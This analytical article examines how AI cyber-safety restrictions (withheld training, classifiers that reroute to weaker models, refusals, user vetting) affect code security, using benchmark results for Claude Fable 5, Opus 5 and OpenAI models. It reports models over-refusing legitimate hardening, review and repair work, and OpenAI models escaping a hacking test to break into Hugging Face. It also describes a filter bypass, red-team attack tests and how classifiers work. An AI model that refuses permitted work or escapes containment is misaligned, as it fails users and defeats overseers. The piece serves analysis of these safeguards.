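Anthropic could probably run at least part of this test. It takes snapshots of its models during training, and an experiment on reducing cyber skill would normally compare versions with more and less of the reduction. Compagna puts the cost of running Opus 5 on all 200 SusVibes tasks at about $1,116, so ten runs of each of two versions would cost only about $22,000.

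The public models also had classifiers, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7, so their leaderboard scores reflect both training and filtering. With the classifiers on, Opus 4.7's CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, and Opus 4.8's from 78.8% to 1.0%. FuncPass on SusVibes showed no comparable drop, so the classifiers apparently let most requests for ordinary features through. The twin would need the same classifiers, or both versions would have to run without any.

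### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80%, but it produced 4 full exploits while Mythos 5 produced 13. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi also attributes the model's weakness at attacks partly to training that Anthropic avoided giving it.

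Finding the memory-size overflow means noticing that a record count chosen by an attacker can make the multiplication wrap around, and a developer needs the same skill to see why the size check is necessary. Exploiting the overflow also requires arranging nearby memory so that the overwritten bytes contain something useful to an attacker, getting past the system's protections, and making the program run the attacker's instructions. Those additional skills are of almost no use for writing the check.

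If leaving out cyber tasks weakens only a model's ability to exploit flaws, those who defend the practice have a strong case. ShayBenMoshe tried to draw a similar distinction in 2023 between knowledge for attack and knowledge for defence, and practice tasks are easier to sort this way than tutorials. A developer can reward a model for finding and fixing flaws without rewarding it for completed exploits, although Anthropic hasn't said that it did this.

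The evidence that leaving out cyber tasks caused the split is weaker. Anthropic also left cyber tasks out of Opus 4.8's training, but that model found flaws in only 38.5% of the targets, about half of Mythos Preview's 76.7%, so leaving them out does not reliably preserve the ability to find flaws. Opus 5 probably caught up because it was better in general, and finding flaws may improve earlier than exploiting them as models get stronger.

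The near tie in finding flaws may also be partly a ceiling effect. Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 all scored between 76% and 80%, despite large differences on other tests. Perhaps no current model can find the flaws in the remaining targets in the time allowed. In that case, Mythos 5 could be considerably better at finding subtle flaws without scoring much higher. Anthropic cites the Firefox results as a second sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws, but that test supplies the crashes in advance. Its partial score measures an early step of exploitation, so it is weak evidence of skill at finding flaws.

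The gap in exploitation is better established. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits in 250 attempts and Mythos 5 produced 221. On ExploitBench, the totals were 99 and 132. The OSS-Fuzz figures of 4 and 13 would be weak evidence on their own, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in twenty.

The critics' argument assumes that a restriction removes the knowledge needed for secure coding. That assumption looks false for Opus 5, which kept its ability to find flaws, at least as far as OSS-Fuzz can measure it. Its good SecPass score therefore can't settle whether secure coding requires that knowledge. Critics can accept every score here and still expect worse code from a model that has lost the ability to find flaws.

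Ability alone doesn't make Opus 5's code secure. Of its 132 working solutions on the leaderboard, 74 failed the hidden security tests. The tasks mostly involve web applications and Python libraries, not memory errors. Leaving exploit practice out of training would do little to explain these failures, since blocking an attack the agent overlooked wouldn't have required knowing how to carry it out.

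## Claude Fable 5: a filter that sends security requests to a weaker model

Anthropic left Claude Fable 5's cyber skills in place and put a filter in front of the model. It released the model on June 9, 2026, under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending critical software. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user receives a notice.

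Mythos 5 is therefore the unrestricted counterpart that the Opus models lacked, but independent testers couldn't access it. Like any classifier, the filter can affect the security of code only by triggering a fallback or a refusal.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that at launch Anthropic's own apps automatically switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, returned a refusal unless the customer had turned on a fallback. Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, recorded each switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could miss the switch.

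### Four categories of cyber work

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. It has four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
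| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities | Allow |

In principle, the filter doesn't affect secure coding or most repairs. But whether a request to look for unknown flaws counts as high-risk depends on whether other models could find the same flaws, which nobody knows before the search. The classifiers also check answers, so they could let the search begin and intervene when a subtle flaw turns up. The request would then go to Opus 4.8, which is likely to miss that flaw.

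Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, a practice it calls the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores the risk of each request from 0 to 100, giving 5 to a request for a login page, 40 to a request to check a file parser for memory errors, and 95 to a request for a working exploit. Blocking everything above 60 would let the parser check through, but blocking everything above 30 would send it to Opus 4.8, even though most people who ask for such a check are developers.

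A low threshold lets fewer harmful requests through by mistake, and someone who finds a small gap in the filter can usually get only harmless requests through it. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected the false alarms to frustrate users. Because Fable 5's filter also targets ordinary work close to misuse, the defenders' argument that a restriction targets misuse is not quite accurate here.

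Anthropic has described how the filter works in Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5. A probe first reads the model's internal activations and picks out any traffic related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the filter uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second model mainly on long tasks carried out by agents, because an attacker would use such tasks to cause widespread harm. Developers also use coding agents for long tasks, so the second model has to distinguish attackers from developers where their activity looks most alike.

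### Rerouting in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI built a similar system for its coding product, Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model the company treated as having high cyber capability. Automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send risky traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with less cyber skill. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic, but acknowledged that legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, would sometimes trigger the monitors.

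Anthropic's filter responds to a request or conversation, while OpenAI's initial checks worked largely on accounts. This matters for code security because, once an account set off OpenAI's monitors, the weaker model could apparently handle all of that developer's work, including login pages and database queries. The developer could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

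At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool notified users of the switch, although API logs showed which model had answered. A developer who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote the code has no reason to review it more carefully.

### The suspension of June 2026

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the filter. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

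Two days later, a group of security leaders organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media reports that the signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also argued that the bypass had only enabled secure code review, which they did not regard as an offensive capability.

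AI Village, a community that has run public tests of AI guardrails at the hacker conference DEF CON, helped draft the letter. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* adds that attackers now exploit newly reported flaws sooner, and that many independent and open-source developers keep up only with the help of coding agents. This argument is about repairing existing software. Both it and the letter's defence of code review could hold even if the filter did not make new code less secure.

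Anthropic's own tests supported the signatories' factual claims. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the signatories independently named some of the same models as having similar capabilities.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic lists debugging as benign. The benefit of the classifier looks small because Opus 4.8, which receives the blocked requests, could find the same vulnerabilities, though it has classifiers of its own.

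### Fable 5's own code in two harnesses

Endor Labs tested Fable 5 twice in the days before the suspension. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reported 59.8% FuncPass and 19.0% SecPass in Claude Code. Compagna inspected the conversations and found no safety refusals in any of the 200 tasks. FuncPass was low because fifteen runs exceeded the 40-minute limit, more than for any other pairing tested until then, and the audit disqualified 38 tasks, mostly for memorised fixes.

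The absence of refusals is good evidence that the filter allows ordinary feature requests, even when the code matters for security. Some requests may still have gone to the weaker model, because Claude Code switches models instead of refusing and records the switch outside the answer. Compagna's next article mentions three tasks that Claude Code never submitted and groups them with refusals. Even if the filter caused all three, they make up only 1.5% of the tasks. The stricter July classifier might have flagged more.

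Fable 5 did much better in the Cursor harness, with 72.6% FuncPass and 29% SecPass, at the time the highest SecPass on the leaderboard (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5, take two*). Compagna saw no fallback to Opus 4.8 in this run but couldn't rule it out, having not tested well enough whether one would be visible. The high score makes heavy use of Opus 4.8 unlikely. Cursor served a mix of Fable 5 variants, some with extended reasoning and some without.

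Compagna found 25 tasks that Fable 5 solved securely only in Cursor. In 13 of them, the code from Claude Code worked but failed the security tests. One example comes from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The task includes a store that saves each item as a file in a single folder, under a key that the user supplies. A key such as `../../etc/passwd` could lead out of that folder, because `..` means "one folder up". In both harnesses, the agent wrote a check that works out the full path and raises an error if it lies outside the folder, and applied it to reading, writing and deleting.

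The store can also list every key that starts with a given prefix, and here the final versions differed. In simplified form:

```python
# In Cursor: the prefix goes through the same check as a key
start = self._checked_path(prefix)    # error if outside the folder

# In Claude Code: the prefix only filters the names in the folder
if name.startswith(prefix):
    yield name
```

The agent in Claude Code had included the check in its first draft, but the harness rejected that draft because the agent had not yet read the file it was about to overwrite. When the agent wrote the code again, it left the check out of the listing function. The model had the same knowledge of path attacks both times, but it lost the check because a rule about editing files forced it to rewrite the code.

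The lost check may not have endangered anyone. The Claude Code version searches only inside the permitted folder, so a hostile prefix matches nothing, but the hidden test requires an error. The failure in another of the 13 tasks was more serious. In Wagtail, a system for managing websites, editors can attach help text to a form field. The Claude Code version copied this text into the page unchanged, so an editor with few permissions could plant a script in it. The agent in Cursor searched the project for the function that makes such text harmless and used it.

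Compagna concludes that the harness explains the difference between the two runs, which seems right. But the choice of model also mattered. In Cursor, about 40% of Fable 5's working solutions were secure, compared with 27% for Opus 4.8 under the same June rules. In Claude Code, the figures were 32% and 20%. Fable 5's filter falls back to Opus 4.8, so a switch makes working code less likely to be secure.

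### A repair task worded like a penetration test

The clearest sign of the filter in coding work comes from a test by the Ruby on Rails project in August, after the classifier had changed. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave eight models 21 tasks on Writebook, a Rails application. The tasks included bug reports, feature requests and security findings, each worded as a developer would file it. Each model tried every task three times, with the same simple harness and its provider's default API settings, and the researchers graded the results with hidden tests.

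Fable 5 solved 57 of its 63 runs, or 90.5%. Three of its six failures were on the repair task worded like a penetration-test report. On the other 20 tasks it solved 57 of 60 runs, or 95.0%, so that one task lowered its score by about 4.5 points. The 95% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's leading score of 92%, which covers all 21 tasks.

Kryukov and Petrov describe the failure as a refusal but don't say whether the classifier or the model's own training caused it. The classifier seems more likely, since the API refuses flagged requests by default. In their September update, they also count three Fable 5 runs that ended without a patch, which is consistent with three blocked requests.

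The task asked for repairs to problems that the report had already identified. Anthropic lists this as a benign use, so by the company's own rules the filter should have allowed the request. The wording probably triggered the filter, because a penetration-test report describes how an attacker got in, and an attacker's request might contain much of the same text. The filter blocked a realistic request and the application's flaws went unfixed, but one task isn't enough to tell how common such blocks are.

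### What a fallback costs

A simple formula gives the cost of sending some requests to a weaker model. Let $f$ be the share of requests that the filter reroutes, $s$ the stronger model's rate of secure solutions and $w$ the weaker model's rate:

$$\text{overall secure rate} = (1-f)\,s + f\,w = s - f\,(s-w)$$

The loss is $f(s-w)$. It is small if the filter rarely fires, or if the two models are about equally good.

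The June SecPass scores in Cursor are $s = 29.0\%$ for Fable 5 and $w = 20.7\%$ for Opus 4.8. They can be used here only if the filter picks tasks at random, Opus 4.8 does the whole of any task it receives, and Fable 5's score doesn't already include fallbacks. The table compares a fallback with a plain refusal, with all figures given as percentages of tasks.

| Share flagged | Fallback: secure | Fallback: working but insecure | Refusal: secure | Refusal: working but insecure |
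|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.6 | 44.2 | 27.6 | 41.4 |
| 20.9 | 27.3 | 45.9 | 22.9 | 34.5 |
| 42 | 25.5 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| 100 | 20.7 | 54.7 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic said at launch that under 5% of sessions had any fallback. At that rate the loss is about 0.4 points, which is less than one task on the leaderboard and too small for any current benchmark to detect. The last row roughly applies to developers who had to go back to Opus 4.8 during the weeks of the suspension.

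The table also shows why a refusal differs from insecure code. If the filter refuses 42% of tasks, SecPass falls by 12 points, but the share of tasks that end in insecure code also falls, from 43.6% to 25.3%, because the user receives less code overall. With a fallback, the user gets more secure code than with refusals, but also nearly twice as much insecure code, all of which appears to work.

If a developer asks a model to fix a security flaw and it refuses, the flaw remains until someone else fixes it. A weaker model might fix the flaw, or it might write a patch that doesn't work and leave the developer believing the flaw is gone.

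In the Rails test, a fallback would probably have helped. Opus 4.8 solved 79% of its own runs. If it had taken over the blocked task and done as well there as elsewhere, the formula gives

$$\tfrac{20}{21}\times 95\% + \tfrac{1}{21}\times 79\% \approx 94\%$$

instead of the 90.5% that Fable 5 scored. In July, Anthropic began offering API customers automatic fallback as an option.

Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, can be used to check the formula. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. R&D World (2026) gives scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 84.3% for Fable 5 with fallback. The formula predicts 86.9% for Fable 5, which is 1.1 points below Mythos 5, but the actual gap was 3.7 points.

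If the other attempts matched Mythos 5's average, the attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 must have succeeded only about 70% of the time, far below Opus 4.8's own average. The flagged tasks may have been harder than the rest, or Opus 4.8 may have struggled to continue work that another model had begun. Some of the difference could be noise.

A second test gave the opposite result. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished alone. Tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%, and Opus 4.8 working alone scored 15.8%. So a switch partway through doesn't always do extra damage, but the figures in the table could be too optimistic by a factor of three.

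### Why security work gets rerouted more often

Anthropic's figure of under 5% is an average over everything people do with Fable 5, most of which has nothing to do with security. Suppose that 4% of sessions involve security work, and that the filter interrupts 60% of those but only 1% of the rest (all three numbers are invented). The overall rate is then

$$0.04\times 60\% + 0.96\times 1\% \approx 3.4\%$$

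This is comfortably below 5%, although anyone who works on security would lose Fable 5 in most sessions.

Measured rates vary widely between tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. thezvi gives a fallback rate of 42% under the older classifiers on FrontierBench, a set of hard engineering tasks. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

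Long tasks also give the filter more chances to fire. If each step of an agent's work has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 40 steps is $1-0.995^{40}$, or about 18%. In Compagna's Claude Code run, Fable 5 made an average of 38.5 tool calls per task and apparently set off few or no alarms, so the rate per step for ordinary features must be far below 0.5%. It could easily be higher for work full of words like "overflow" and "attacker".

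The filter therefore responds to whether a request looks like security work, not whether the resulting code matters for security. The SusVibes requests describe ordinary features, while the Rails task described its flaws openly. A developer who asks for a password check will probably get code from Fable 5, but is more likely to get an answer from Opus 4.8 if they then ask which attacks the check allows.

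That second developer may lose more than the table suggests, because the two models differ more at finding flaws than at writing secure code. On Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, with classifiers off, Mythos 5 found a flaw in 80% of targets and Opus 4.8 in 38.5%. If every such request falls back to Opus 4.8, $f$ is 1 and the loss is 41.5 points, about half of what the stronger model would have found. The test also involves writing exploits, so it is an imperfect proxy for code review. But a rule against finding flaws that other models miss causes this kind of loss by design, because the fallback model is unlikely to catch those flaws.

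### Do flaws come from safety settings?

Some opponents of the filter reject the idea that it makes models write worse code. Veracode's *Why Restricting AI Code Security Tools Is the Wrong Answer*, written by a signatory of the open letter, argues that restricting Fable 5 mostly hurts defenders. Security teams had begun to use it to detect vulnerabilities, sort through alerts and review code. They can't replace it quickly because their contracts, logging and procedures are built around one provider, while attackers can turn to other models, including foreign ones that anyone can download.

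The same author lists the usual flaws in AI-written code, such as injection and broken authentication, and writes that "none of these emerge from a model's safety settings". The author thinks they come from the code itself, however someone produced it, and proposes automatic checks on every change, with a person approving the risky ones. Veracode sells such checks, and the article recommends the company's own platform.

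These positions are compatible, because a filter can block access to a model that reviews code well without making that model write worse code. The claim about safety settings holds for code that Fable 5 writes, but it is too strong for rerouted requests. For those requests, the safety setting determines which model writes the code, and Opus 4.8 left the flaw in 73% of its working solutions in Cursor, compared with 60% for Fable 5. The author also doesn't test the claim, and "the code itself" doesn't explain why a model wrote a flaw.

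Fable 5 was the best performer on the June leaderboard, but most of its working code was insecure even with little or no interference from the filter. Removing the filter would have left nearly all of those flaws in place.

### Looser rules for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic soon narrowed the restriction. The classifiers on Claude Opus 5, released in July, allow any user to search source code for vulnerabilities. They still block penetration testing, exploit writing and searches of compiled programs. Attackers more often have to work from compiled programs because they lack the source code. Anthropic said that finding bugs is a core part of developing secure software, and that allowing it would help engineers and hobbyists "produce more secure code".

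Here Anthropic comes close to conceding the critics' point. It accepts that blocking reviews lets more vulnerabilities reach the public, though it doesn't suggest that the filter made Fable 5 write worse code. Anthropic expected the new classifiers to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The rate on FrontierBench fell by a similar proportion, from 42% to 5%. Applied to the Cursor figures from June, the FrontierBench drop would cut the loss caused by fallback from 3.5 points to 0.4.

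A classifier can tell source code from compiled programs more easily than it can judge how hard a flaw is to find. But Thezvi observes that drawing the line there favours companies that publish only compiled programs, since outsiders can't use the model to look for flaws in them. A hospital also can't use the model to check a closed program it depends on, unless Anthropic approves the hospital for reduced safeguards.

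Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with the same permission to search source code. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. The announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop comes from allowing work that the old rules forbade, and blocking that work wasn't an error. Fable 5.1 has stronger cyber skills than Opus 5, so Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for it. In the company's tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's.

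In the Rails test, Fable 5.1 completed the repairs that Fable 5 had refused, but it solved 58 of 63 runs, only one more than Fable 5. Blocking that one task therefore had little effect on the total, though it mattered to anyone who needed the repair.

Fable 5.1 also took first place on the Agent Security League, with 87.2% FuncPass and 37.4% SecPass in Claude Code. Its SecPass is nearly double the 19.6% that Compagna now gives Fable 5 in the same harness. About half of the gain came from writing more code that worked, partly because there were no timeouts. The rest came from an increase in the share of working solutions that were secure, which Haynes says rose from 32.4% to 42.9%. Much of that increase depends on Endor Labs not counting memorised fixes as successes. If they are counted, the share rises only from 41% to 44%.

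The looser filter can't explain much of the gain, because Compagna found no safety refusals when testing Fable 5 on these tasks. Fable 5.1 is also a different model, and it ran on a newer version of Claude Code.

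## Refusals of requests to check and harden software

After writing a program, developers review it, tighten its settings and fix the flaws they find, often with an AI model's help. If the model refuses, flaws may remain, as they did when Fable 5 failed the Rails repair task.

### Requests from a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals of requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. It analysed 2,390 single requests and the answers of three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B.

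The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. They most often refused requests for system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to leave attackers fewer ways in. They refused 43.8% of those requests, 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities, and none of the requests to analyse logs.

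The wording of requests also affected refusals. Campbell and colleagues looked for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and for phrases that claim permission, such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized".

| Requests | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Without attack words | 11.2 |
| With attack words | 30.5 |
| Without a claim of permission | 11.6 |
| With a claim of permission | 21.8 |
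| With attack words, without a claim of permission | 28.7 |
| With both | 50.0 |

Requests with attack words were refused 2.72 times as often as the others. The paper calls the two groups "semantically equivalent", but they are different requests that students happened to write, and those with attack words may have asked for riskier things. For example, Llama refused a request for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. The students wanted it for training, but it is still an attack tool.

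The evidence on permission is better because the researchers removed the claim of permission from the requests and kept the task the same. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But the published percentages imply that only about 120 requests claimed permission, so removing the claim prevented about ten refusals. The 50% in the last row seems to be five refusals out of ten requests.

By the same arithmetic, only about 118 requests contained an attack word, and they account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had some other trigger. Campbell and colleagues found that a statistical model could predict refusals fairly well from the overall meaning of a request, but hardly at all from attack words and claims of permission. They conclude that models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning. This is plausible, and a defender would find that resemblance harder to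 avoid than a list of words.

The scoring is the study's main weakness. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. Some of the phrases, like "I can't help", are good signs of a refusal, but others, like "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", are not. A complete analysis of a virus might call the file potentially malicious, and good hardening advice might warn that an open port could be used for an attack. This could have inflated the refusal rates for the tasks where they were highest.

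Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program had marked 50% of them as refusals, while the researchers marked 35%, and the two sets of labels matched on 80% of the answers. Those figures imply that about 35 of the 100 answers the program marked weren't refusals, and that it missed about five real ones. The exact rates, including the 43.8%, are therefore unreliable, but the models clearly refused some legitimate work.

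### Newer models

The three models in that study are several generations old. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026) tested eight newer models by asking them to attack websites. In one setting, the researchers ran simple practice sites on their own machine but displayed them under real web addresses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max refused every task, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13%.

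In a more realistic setting, where the researchers inserted flawed pages into the content of real websites, the two Claude models never refused, while GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time. A single model could therefore refuse every request in one setting and none in another, so an average refusal rate is a poor predictor of how often a given developer will be refused.

These results don't show whether over-refusal of defensive work has become more or less common since 2024. The tasks were attacks, and the sites were in sectors such as healthcare and power supply, where Jones and colleagues think models should refuse. They also tested models through only one harness, without the newer classifiers that Anthropic put in front of Fable 5. The public evidence on whether 2026's strongest models refuse to review and repair code is mostly individual cases.

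### Hugging Face's attack log

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the company's data processing, which let the agents run their own code. They then collected passwords and keys and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

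The security team first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The requests included real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the messages that controlled the attack, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The team used it to work out the sequence of events and which credentials the attackers had touched. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that the team did not have to send the stolen credentials outside the company.

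Campbell and colleagues found no refusals for log analysis, but a student can ask how to search a log without sending anything harmful. Hugging Face had to send the log's contents, which were full of working attacks. Over-refusal can therefore depend on the material a defender needs to examine as well as on the task.

The harm to security is harder to establish. Hugging Face fixed the two flaws and doesn't say that the blocked requests delayed the repair. In *The safety penalty*, a column for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) says that switching models delayed the response, but not by how much. A delay could matter because an attacker can get back in with any stolen password that the company hasn't yet identified and replaced.

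In an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from the case that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". The company was more careful in its own disclosure, which recommends having a model that can run locally ready before an incident but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

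OpenAI (2026) later revealed that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual classifiers for the test. The attackers therefore had fewer restrictions than the defenders, but they weren't criminals who had gained that advantage from an open model. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its programme for vetted defenders.

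### A scan of one's own project

The second case is closer to ordinary software development. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online course company Coursera, had just released OpenWorker, an open-source agent that writes documents, sends messages and updates calendars. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes asking coding agents to review the project's security and gives an example prompt, a single sentence that tells the agent to scan the code for vulnerabilities.

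Neither of the two leading products completed the review. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible ways to attack OpenWorker but then refused to go further. In Claude Code, Fable 5's safeguards flagged the request, and Claude Code apparently offered to continue with a less capable model. Ng's team then ran two open Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, in OpenWorker itself. Ng writes that this let the team complete the review and gain confidence in the system.

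This is a clear case of over-refusal in the everyday sense, since the team owned the code, had published it, and wanted to fix whatever it found. Ng writes that refusing such a request has no security benefit. That is true of the team's own request, but the code is public, so anyone could have sent the same files with the same prompt. Ng also campaigns for open models and was promoting an open harness. Ng doesn't report in the letter how many flaws the open models found or whether the closed ones would have found more.

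Ng's request should succeed more often with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, whose looser rules allow searches of source code.

### Why the same request can serve an attacker

Developers defend these refusals mainly on the grounds that a model often can't identify who is asking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. A defender can run the exploit on a repaired server to confirm that the repair works, but an attacker can make the identical request and run the same code on any server whose owner hasn't yet installed the repair.

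Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 get a warning or a refusal, with an offer of safer help such as a tool that checks which version of React is installed. That tool would be enough for many defenders, since most only need to know whether to update. It wouldn't help someone who wants to test a repair they wrote themselves.

Stating a good purpose doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can state one too. Jones and colleagues told Claude Code that they were Wikipedia security engineers who needed to test a login page, and Claude Code refused because it couldn't verify the claim. If attackers claim permission more often than real defenders do, a model could be right to treat the claim as a warning sign, which would explain the result in the competition study.

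Models that rely on other clues can refuse harmless requests and agree to harmful ones. Jones and colleagues found that Claude Code refused to attack a site with Wikipedia's address but agreed to attack one at "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself. A user can redirect "localhost" to someone else's server, or give a harmless practice site a famous address. They suggest that agents investigate what the target really is before deciding. That could help with websites, but a copy of source code looks the same whoever holds it.

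Critics reply that attackers don't need the restricted models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said after the Hugging Face attack that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". This argument is strong for tasks like Ng's scan, which GLM 5.2 completed, but weaker for tasks that only the best closed models can do, which are the ones developers worry about most. OpenAI says that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 focus on making large-scale misuse harder, because the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. By that reasoning, a single scan of one project should rarely be worth blocking.

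### Vetting the user

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that check who a user is and then relax the safeguards on that user's account. Permission then depends on an application with documents rather than on what the user says in the conversation, where anyone can lie.

| Programme and level | Main work it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
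| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with US government involvement in the review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware, testing repairs | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research, testing exploits | Organisations and individuals |

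Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that developers can use the company's generally available models to review code or patch known problems without approval. If the classifiers follow that rule, most of the people who could leave flaws in ordinary software don't need to apply for approval.

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. The newsletter calls the block "the right call". It also suggests that early approvals went to people with public work, such as published research or credited discoveries. A developer who maintains a small library and has never published on security would have less public work to show.

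Anthropic aims to vet applicants in two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though demand has slowed the latter. Two days is too long for a company in the position of Hugging Face, whose attackers spread through its systems over a weekend. Vetting helps such a company only if the company applies before it needs access. The company must also keep meeting the conditions, which include storing data with Anthropic in most cases and, from December 15, giving up long-lived access keys.

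OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to make their filters more precise for everyone. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news article, describes a second check in which a separate reasoning model decides whether to release flagged output. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces another approach. Anthropic's code-checking product, Claude Security, now runs on Mythos 5, so customers can get the stronger model's findings without open-ended access to it. The article also announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

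### Blocks that remain after approval

Some cyber defenders meet refusals even after OpenAI has vetted them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates for many defenders across the leading models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* calls refusals the sector's "standing complaint". When OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, it said the model addressed feedback from researchers who had met "persistent refusals" with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was available only to vetted users.

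OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced attack requests that each model completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 |

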